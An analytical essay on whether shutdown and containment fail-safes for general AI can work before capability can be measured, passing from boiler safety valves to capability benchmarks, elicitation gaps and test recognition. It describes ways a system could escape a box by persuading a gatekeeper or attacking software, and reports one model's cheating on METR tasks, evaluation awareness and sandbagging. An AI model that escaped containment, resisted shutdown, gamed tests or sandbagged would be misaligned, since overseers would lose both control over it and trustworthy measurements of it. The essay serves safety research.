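# Can fail-safe mechanisms for general AI be designed before its capabilities can be measured?

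## Fail-safes, general AI and why measurement matters

A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings a system to a safe state when it fails or leaves its permitted limits. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off the wheels, so they engage if a pipe splits or a carriage uncouples. The tension in an elevator's cable keeps its brakes open, and if the cable snaps, the brakes grip the shaft's rails. The designer of such a brake must know the heaviest load it has to hold, but doesn't have to predict which part will break.

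Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to switch off or confine AI systems, and most seem to need some limit on what the system can do. It is unclear how anyone could establish such a limit for a system with general abilities.

### Buttons and valves

The emergency stop, the red button on an industrial machine, relies on a person to recognise a hazard and press it. It then halts the machine as fast as possible, even if stopping that quickly damages the machine. Designers wire the button as a normally closed circuit, so current flows while the machine runs and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire also interrupts the current and stops the machine. But no wiring can help if the operator misses the hazard or notices it too late.

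A boiler's safety valve works without an operator. A spring or a weight presses a disc down over an opening while the steam pushes up from below. If the holding force is F and the area of the disc is A, the valve opens once the pressure exceeds F/A. For example, a disc of two square inches held down by a force of 100 pounds lifts once the pressure exceeds 50 pounds per square inch.

To choose the force and the size of the opening, the designer needs to know the boiler's maximum allowable working pressure, which is the most the vessel may safely bear, and how fast the boiler can make steam. The steam rate matters because a valve that opens on time but too narrowly will not keep the pressure down. The Iowa Legislature's *Safety valves* (2025), a rule for power boilers installed before July 1983, requires valves that can discharge all the steam the boiler can generate without letting the pressure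 rise more than 5 percent above the highest valve setting or more than 6 percent above the maximum allowable working pressure. Engineers calculate the required capacity from the heating surface, the area of metal through which the fire heats the water. For a gas-fired watertube boiler, they allow 10 pounds of steam per hour for every square foot. A boiler of this type with 400 square feet of heating surface therefore needs valves that can pass at least 4,000 pounds an hour, even if no one has observed it producing that much steam.

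Inspectors then check the valve in place. According to the National Board's *Pressure Relief Devices*, a guide for boiler inspectors, the valve is the last protection if every other control fails. The inspector compares its set pressure with the vessel's maximum, looks for broken seals that could mean tampering, and has the owner lift the test lever. For most valves, the pressure under the disc must be at least 75 percent of the set pressure during this test. If the valve sticks shut, the owner must take the equipment out of service immediately.

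The valve's history complicates this picture a little, because Denis Papin fitted one to his steam digester, an early pressure cooker, in 1679, long before engineers had compact pressure gauges. He could do so because the valve itself in effect measures the pressure by comparing it with a known force. But some early locomotive valves were too small to vent an unattended boiler, and boilers exploded. People could also disable an adequate valve by holding it down. At Greenwich in 1803, one of Richard Trevithick's engines blew up after the boy in charge went off to catch eels and left the valve under its working load.

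The analogy with a steam safety valve is imperfect because a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to disable its own fail-safe, whereas steam cannot hold the valve shut.

### Shutdown, containment, capability and propensity

A shutdown mechanism is any means of stopping a running AI system. Developers may build it into the system, or someone may apply it from outside, as with the AI "kill switch" under discussion in California in September 2026. Containment restricts what a running system can reach or affect, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a strict form in which the system cannot exchange information with the outside world, openly or covertly, without its overseers' authorisation. In the boiler analogy, containment resembles the shell and an automatic shutdown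 mechanism resembles the valve.

General AI is a system competent across most cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody specifically built it for. This breadth matters for safety engineering because the system can take up tasks its designer never considered, so no one has a list of everything it might do. The designer of a chess program, by contrast, knows all the possible moves, and the worst the program can do through its ordinary output is play a bad one.

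Capability is what a system can do if it tries and is properly equipped. Propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. A language model that could write working attack code but refuses every request for it has the capability but not the propensity. Similarly, a boiler may have run at low output every day for ten years, but the Iowa rule bases its valve size on the most steam it could make. The Iowa Legislature also accounts for what a boiler is connected to. Where boilers at different pressures share piping, it requires enough valve capacity on the low-pressure side for the maximum output of all of them. An AI system with access to tools, money or other AI systems may likewise be able to do much more than the same system alone.

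### The dependence argument

With these terms, the difficulty can take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. A shutdown or containment mechanism works only against systems below some level of capability, or else it must act when a system reaches that level.
2. Knowing which side of the level a system is on requires an upper bound on its capability: a justified claim that it cannot do more than a stated amount.
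3. No present method gives such a bound for a general system.

Therefore, no one can know that the mechanism will work. We can call this the dependence argument, because it makes confidence in a fail-safe depend on a measurement that nobody can yet make.

The argument is a reconstruction that combines worries writers on AI safety tend to raise separately and for other purposes. Vincent Conitzer recently came close to stating it in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), where he considers any plan to assess whether an AI system has dangerously high general capability and to shut it down if so. He warns that "by the time the risk is realized, it may already be too late", because almost any goal gives a capable system grounds to stay running, since it cannot pursue that goal once switched off. A system that has become dangerous may therefore also have become able to block its own shutdown.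 Conitzer raises the worry to introduce a way around it, which is to build an AI system whose primary goal is to be shut down.

Conitzer's worry about timing is closely linked to the dependence argument, which is about knowledge. In his scenario, shutdown comes too late because the operators learn of the capability only when the system already has it. If operators had a trustworthy upper bound on a system's capabilities before running it, they would not need to wait for signs of danger.

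Much of the writing on containment supports the claim that fail-safe mechanisms stop working above some level of AI capability. Yampolskiy and Fox hold that any attempt to box in an AI system might fail against a superintelligence, which could talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it or find a physical channel that its builders had thought harmless. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Alexey Turchin (2021) collected more than fifty ideas for confinement and arranged them in layers, as in a nuclear power plant. He concluded that the layers together might well hold a system of roughly human ability but would probably not hold a superintelligent one. These arguments rest on plausibility, since nobody has a superintelligence on which to test a box. Still, it would be surprising if a barrier built by people of limited ability held equally well against every level of ability.

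Testers need an upper bound on the system's capability, not just any measurement of it. Suppose the mechanism fails at capability level L, and holds if the system's true capability, c, is below L. If the system scores s on a range of tasks, measured on the same scale, the testers learn that c is at least s. Even if s is below L, c may be above L, because the system may have abilities that the tests did not bring out. The testers therefore need a number u below L and good reason to believe that c is no greater than u.

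This version of the argument understates the problem, because someone must also find L. For a boiler, L is the maximum allowable working pressure, which engineers can calculate. Turchin suggests that a safe operating level for AI might be around the ability of ten people working together, an intuitive bet based on how many people a boss typically manages in a small organisation. He estimates that anything above the ability of a thousand people would be unsafe. That leaves a hundredfold range in which an operator would have little guidance. Turchin also doubts that a single scale is enough, because a system's danger depends on some combination of specific skills such as coding, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving. The safe limit may therefore be a boundary across several kinds of ability rather than a single level.

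The argument rests mostly on the premise that no present method supplies the bound, which better methods could make false. An engineer can measure a boiler's heating surface from outside and use a rule supported by experience to calculate the most steam the boiler can produce. The premise is that AI currently has no comparable measure.

### Designing a mechanism and knowing that it works

The premises do not support the stronger conclusion that nobody can design a fail-safe for general AI before general capability can be measured. A developer could build a containment system today that would hold every general AI ever run inside it, yet she might have no way to show this to a sceptic or to herself. Engineers were in roughly that position when they fitted early safety valves without a reliable figure for the boiler's maximum output, and some of their valves were large enough.

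A safety device with a sound design can also fail if it is assembled wrongly. In a fatal accident at Cardiff in 1909, an eight-month-old boiler on the Rhymney Railway exploded. Its safety valve was of an established type, but someone had assembled it wrongly, and such a fault could be hard to see from outside.

Yampolskiy and Fox report a similar division among pessimists about safety mechanisms for self-improving AI. Some doubt that the problem has a solution, while others accept that it might have one but doubt that anyone could prove the solution correct.

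The difference between a fail-safe that cannot be designed and one that cannot yet be verified may seem academic to the person deciding whether to switch a system on. If she cannot tell a mechanism that would work from one that would fail, she has no more reason to trust the first than the second. The difference matters more to researchers, who would have little reason to look for a design if none could work. If some designs may work but nobody can yet verify them, it makes sense to build candidates now while other people improve the measurements.

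A further question is how much certainty "know" requires. Boiler inspectors have no mathematical proof that a valve will open, but people reasonably stand next to boilers on the strength of a calculation, a margin of a few percent and a lever test. If knowing required proof, the dependence argument would apply to boilers as well. The argument is interesting only as a claim that general AI lacks even the ordinary grounds for confidence that engineers accept elsewhere.

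### Three kinds of reply

Critics can respond to the argument by denying that every mechanism depends on capability, by claiming that capability can be bounded well enough, or by accepting the conclusion but still defending partial protection. Some authors lean towards more than one of these responses.

If a system is willing to let people switch it off, its ability to stop them matters much less. Nate Soares, Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors have worked on systems of this kind. Yampolskiy and Fox take a similar but stronger position. They argue that safety has to come from stable goals built in from the beginning, since a superintelligent agent could probably outwit any constraint that humans impose. Measurement still matters for a willing system. As Conitzer points out, such a system is useful only if people can judge well when to shut it down and then act on that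 judgment, and they may have trouble assessing it. They would also have to establish that the willingness is real and will last, which is a claim about the system's propensities that has to cover circumstances no one has tested.

Turchin leans towards bounding capability, more by imposing a limit than by measuring one. He argues that developers should keep an AI system at a useful but manageable level, above all by preventing it from improving itself, just as operators of a nuclear power plant keep the chain reaction steady rather than plan to contain a nuclear explosion. Yampolskiy and Michaël Trazzi have proposed a related idea, "artificial stupidity", which means deliberately lowering a system's abilities. Such a limit would supply the missing upper bound if it held, so the approach depends on how well developers can check that it does.

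The argument for partial protection is that a fail-safe may be worth having if it improves the odds, even though nobody can be sure it will work. Yampolskiy and Fox regard boxing as a stopgap that may be useful until superhuman systems arrive, and Conitzer offers his own proposal as one tool among others. Turchin illustrates the idea with a calculation. If a system has one chance in 10,000 of making a disastrous error each time people consult it, and they consult it only 1,000 times, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90 percent. Limited use can thus make an imperfect safeguard worth having. But the one in 10,000 is an assumption. For a real system, someone would have to estimate the probability, and it would change with the system's capability, since the same box would be less effective around a more capable system.

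## What measuring general capability could mean

The dependence argument requires an upper bound on what a system can do, which has to be expressed on some scale. Boiler engineers measure capacity in pounds of steam per hour. For general capability, researchers have proposed single scores, profiles of separate abilities, and indices calculated from test results. Most of these measures exist to compare systems or track progress, so it isn't obvious that any of them would help someone decide whether containment will hold.

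### One score for all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter make the most general proposal, treating intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any test fits this pattern. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change her guesses.

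An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, a computable rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
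- E is the set of all such environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification but supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments.

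The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless at everything except chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can compute Υ, because no general method computes K. To show that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell them apart from programs that need more time. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a definition, not a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness later looked for a workable substitute. A tester can try only a finite sample of environments. Since no term in the sum is negative, her results would give a lower bound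 on Υ, and testing more environments could raise that bound.

The designer of a box would learn very little from even the exact value of Υ. Suppose that escaping from the box is an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, which is far too few for a real computer network. If two agents do equally well everywhere else, but one always escapes and the other never does, their scores differ by less than one part in 10^30. In practice, a talent for escaping would probably help in other environments too. But the formula gives the least weight to complicated environments, including the ones that matter for containment.

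K also depends on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable languages. But K is an exponent in each environment's weight, so a change of 10 bits can multiply that weight by 1,024.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects any absolute scale of this kind. He argues that intelligence is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that at present people can meaningfully assess only the scope that matters to humans.

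Chollet also distinguishes intelligence from skill. Developers can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, so a high score may reflect only how much of each they provided. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, taking into account how far those tasks differ from what it has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

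In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program" that responds to situations in a task. During training, the task scores each response, and the system uses this feedback to produce a better program. The final program then responds to new situations. For a game-playing AI, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests on this idea. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what Chollet considers innate in humans, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. People find them easy, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of the private puzzles in the second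 version, ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced interactive environments and a measure called action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people on average across the private environments.

A score on such a test can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with a standard harness and 95 percent with one that helps it keep track of the moves it has already tried. The lower score is fairer for comparing it with other models that used the standard harness, but the higher score matters more for an upper bound, because a box has to hold the system even when it is best equipped. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes a system's tools, settings and computing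 budget in what an evaluation has to specify.

Learning efficiency matters for containment because a system that learns fast may be harder to contain on its tenth day than on its first. But a poor ARC-AGI score would not be reassuring, since a system that already knew a great deal about computer security might be able to escape without learning anything new. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge while doing very badly on ARC-AGI puzzles. It also warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle more than general intelligence.

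### Profiles of abilities

Whether one number can describe a system's capability is partly an empirical question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 percent of the variation.

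Krakauer also found that this pattern, which seems to favour a single score, weakened over time. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. The high early figures also somewhat overstate the case for a single score, because newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything.

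The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has long worked on the alternative, describing a system by a profile of abilities. The most developed version is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The paper provides 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds it requires. Each rating runs from 0 to "5 or above". For example, the well-known puzzle in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

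A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 AI models and plotted each one's success against the demands to find its ability level on each scale. These levels can predict results on questions the system has never seen. In their example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question that demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, can't be used to predict which problems a system will get wrong.

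Zhou and colleagues fixed their scales in advance because factors extracted from test results depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks researchers include. That makes their profiles more useful to a safety engineer than Krakauer's factor, since adding a new model would not change the other models' levels. Their predictions were also better than rival methods' on unfamiliar benchmarks. But each prediction concerns a single question, whereas a system trying to leave a box could take many steps and try again after each failure.

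*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a profile of ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of testing. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

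In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage would earn nine points for speed, even though it could not retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead for this reason and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

A fail-safe that waited for a total score of 100 might also act much too late. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run a sophisticated cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, could arrive before AGI does.

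### Time horizons and combined indices

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports capability as a length of time. Its researchers assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

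p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it is not how long a model can run continuously.

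The 50 percent mark is convenient for tracking progress, but a fail-safe also has to handle unlikely successes. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 2 hours and a 1 percent chance on tasks of about 750 hours. If one escape in a hundred attempts is too many, the designer has to consider the 750-hour tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks METR used in June 2026 took people between a few minutes and a day, so the designer would be extrapolating the curve far beyond the data.

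The reading also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. R&D World reports the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
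| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest and is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model exploits a loophole. That makes sense for a ranking, because the model hasn't done the work. But a fail-safe designer should be more interested in the cheating, because a model that gets around the rules of a test has shown some of the skill it would need to get around containment, and counting the attempt as a failure hides that skill.

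METR has since revised its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure", reported the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check, but remained weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

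*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task such models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, that length grows about tenfold in a year, and a twofold safety margin would last less than four months.

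Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures greatly overstate what AI can do. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which suggest much shorter horizons for real work. He argues that tests a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how soon AI will take over research, but it is less reassuring about fail-safes, because Naam's data describe how often AI succeeds at ordinary work, while a fail-safe has to hold against the best a system can do.

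Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, distinguish average from best-case performance in much the same way. They argue that benchmarks can overstate capability, because developers can train for anything precise enough to test, or understate it, because an agent may fail over something incidental such as a rate limit. To look for the best case, they gave one agent a single realistic job, building a simple iPhone app and publishing it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, and the experiment cost about $1,000 in total. In their survey of similar experiments, the same system's horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for working with text.

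The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on a wider range of evidence by combining results from dozens of benchmarks. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, and the curve's steepness varies by benchmark. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as their sets of benchmarks overlap enough to link them. This helps because researchers keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy.

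The index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 20 to every C and every D would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch has to fix the scale by convention. Nobody knows what a model with an index of 150 could do to a particular box, whereas a boiler inspector knows what 150 pounds per square inch does to a steel plate.

Anthropic has a similar index, which Thomas describes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*. In November 2026, METR used it to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

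### Two systems and one trigger

Suppose the operators of a box want to shut a system down once it becomes too capable, and that the only abilities that matter are attacking software and persuading people. They rate each ability from 0 to 10 and write the results as a capability vector, a list with one level for each ability. System A has the vector (8, 3) and system B has (4, 7). Conitzer's paper on shutdown includes a theorem about such vectors.

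One capability profile exceeds another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. In the ten-ability profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 exceeds GPT-4 in this sense, so there is no dispute about which is more capable. But if system A is better at attacking software and system B is better at persuasion, neither exceeds the other.

To use a single trigger level, the operators have to combine each system's software and persuasion scores into one number. If they give software a weight of 0.7 and persuasion 0.3, A scores 6.5 and B scores 4.9. If they swap the weights, A scores 4.5 and B scores 6.1. A trigger at 5.5 stops only A in the first case and only B in the second. The systems themselves don't determine which weights are right, so the level at which a system is too capable is undefined until someone chooses the weights.

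The box might seem to settle the choice. Suppose an attacker rated 7 or more can break its software, and a persuader rated 6 or more can persuade its human gatekeeper. A third system, C, has the vector (6, 5).

| System | Software attack | Persuasion | Total | Can it get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 11 | Yes, through the software |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | Yes, through the gatekeeper |
| C | 6 | 5 | 11 | No |

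A, B and C have the same total score, and changing the weights doesn't separate C from the other two. C is exactly halfway between A and B on both abilities, so its weighted score is always halfway between theirs. Any trigger low enough to stop both A and B must also stop C, which the box could have held.

The operators can still build a usable number from this box's weak points. They divide the software rating by 7 and the persuasion rating by 6, take the larger result, and stop any system whose result is 1 or more. This rule stops A and B but allows C. However, the number only measures how close a system is to defeating this box, and the formula would have to change if the gatekeeper did.

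### What a fail-safe needs from a measure

The designer of this box needs good reason to believe that a system's software ability is below 7 and its persuasion is below 6. She doesn't need to know whether A is more intelligent than B. How well the system translates poetry matters only if that skill helps it with software or persuasion. Bounding two abilities should be easier than bounding all of them, but a low test score doesn't establish an upper bound on either.

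Real attacks may also combine abilities. Suppose a system could escape by persuading the gatekeeper to run a small program and then using that program to exploit a flaw, and that this takes a rating of only 5 in each ability. C, which was safe before, can now escape. Each way out of the box has its own profile of demands, in the terms that Zhou and colleagues use for test questions. The box holds if every way out has at least one demand that the system can't meet.

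Even that condition may be too optimistic, because systems can use a strength to make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers use very long inputs to compensate for a model's missing long-term memory, and search tools to compensate for unreliable recall. They consider these clumsy workarounds that hide a lack of general intelligence. But a workaround can be enough for a system to escape containment, so a score of zero for memory would not rule out a plan that seems to need memory.

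A general index could still serve as an early warning. If abilities rise and fall together, as they did in Krakauer's earlier data, a system with a low overall score is unlikely to be outstanding at attacking software, and a sudden jump in the score is a good reason to retest dangerous abilities. The warning becomes less reliable as models specialise.

The hardest part is probably listing the ways out of the box. With a general system, the designer can't be sure she has thought of them all, and an upper bound on two abilities doesn't protect against an attack that uses a third. She can shorten the list by changing the box. For example, persuasion matters much less if no single person can open it.

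## Why tests show what a system can do but not what it cannot

To check that a system's software ability is below 7, the designer of the box could give the system tasks at level 7. If it succeeds, its ability is at least 7. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or too little computing time, or the system may have held back. Even a system that lacks the ability may gain it when someone gives it a better tool.

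In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether the model could do better than it did.

### How much a failure proves

A failed test is still some evidence of inability. Its weight depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to pass, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate it. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial reveals a harmful behaviour if the system is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptably safe. After n independent trials that reveal nothing, testers should multiply their odds that the system is dangerous by:

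((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

Suppose a skilled team trying to reveal a dangerous behaviour succeeds 90 percent of the time with a dangerous system and 10 percent of the time with a safe one. A single failure then divides the odds of danger by nine, which lowers a 50 percent chance to 10 percent. A fixed list of 520 prompts can give much weaker evidence. If each prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the behaviour in a dangerous system and a 0.05 percent chance in a safe one, 520 clean results only lower the chance of danger from 50 to about 44 percent. With rates ten times higher, the same results lower it to about 7 percent. Kaur, who works for a security company, concludes that present benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

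The calculation needs a value for q₁. Testers could estimate it by trying their procedure on systems known to have the ability, much as a laboratory checks a new blood test on patients known to have the disease. They cannot do this for an ability that no system has yet shown.

### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could do with better elicitation. In a well-known early case described by Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a common type of memory flaw on one benchmark. When other researchers put the same model in better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times.

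In 2026, a model's test results can still vary widely with the software around it, called the harness. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware, on a target with nine planted weaknesses. The model found all nine inside a full pipeline with pattern detection, hand-written examples and a tool that checks for crashes. Without the handcrafted parts, it produced no confirmed crash and cited the right line of code for only two of the weaknesses. The paper also cites a comparison in which the same model passed between 20 and 80 percent of 89 tasks, depending on the harness.

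Riegler and colleagues conclude that much of what people call a model's capability belongs to the system around it, since people had built most of the skill into the pipeline. That is a fair way to assign credit or blame, but it doesn't reassure someone designing a box to contain the model, because the box has to hold the model together with any software the model can obtain or write.

Larger budgets can also raise scores, though unevenly. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rises with the money spent per task. On a test of defensive work, however, the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as some lower-scoring models. Testers therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for one model or task is large enough for another. Thorough elicitation is also expensive. Kapoor and colleagues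 mention an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. Testers can't afford to repeat that hundreds of times, so large benchmarks use smaller budgets per task.

Published tests often fall further short of what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. Among those where the gap could be measured, the median paper used models 10.45 points below the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates. Only 21 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

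Small losses in elicitation compound. As Gringras and Salahshoor point out, if nine separate settings each reduce a model's performance by 5 percent, and the losses are independent, the model keeps only 63 percent of it. A paper's claim that "AI cannot do this" may therefore describe an old model with most of its tools switched off.

Even perfect elicitation would only show what the system could do on the day of the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a model might later use newer models as tools. It might also learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task can look safe yet still reach the required skill in this way.

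Containment is a harder case than misuse. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only need to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities, and they may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. But containment has to hold the system itself, which may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at finding them.

### Models that recognise tests

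The calculations above assume that a system performs as well as it can when tested, but a model that can tell a test from real use could deliberately underperform.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction served a real need. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, where guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

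A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, but some models do. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now distinguish tests from deployment more often.

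Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on this awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. However, the figures may be too low, because their measurement has an elicitation gap too. Using the same questions for every model lowered the measured score by up to 0.08, and the researchers did not test whether models lied about what they recognised. The figures may also be too high, because the real conversations came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic.

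Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews several experiments on it. Models can underperform when researchers instruct or train them to, and can roughly imitate the results of a weaker model. There is much less evidence that models underperform without instruction. It comes from a few experiments, and the models' reasons are hard to establish.

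Even a modest chance of sandbagging limits what a large number of tests can show. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of recognising an evaluation and holding back throughout. A clean result can then reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of ten at most, whether it covers a hundred trials or a million. As Kaur argues more generally, if one decision by the model governs all its answers, the trials are no longer independent, and adding more soon stops helping.

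### Mahran's partition theory

Mahran, who works at the software company Incorta, argues that better elicitation can't fully solve these problems, because what a test can establish also depends on what the evaluator can perceive.

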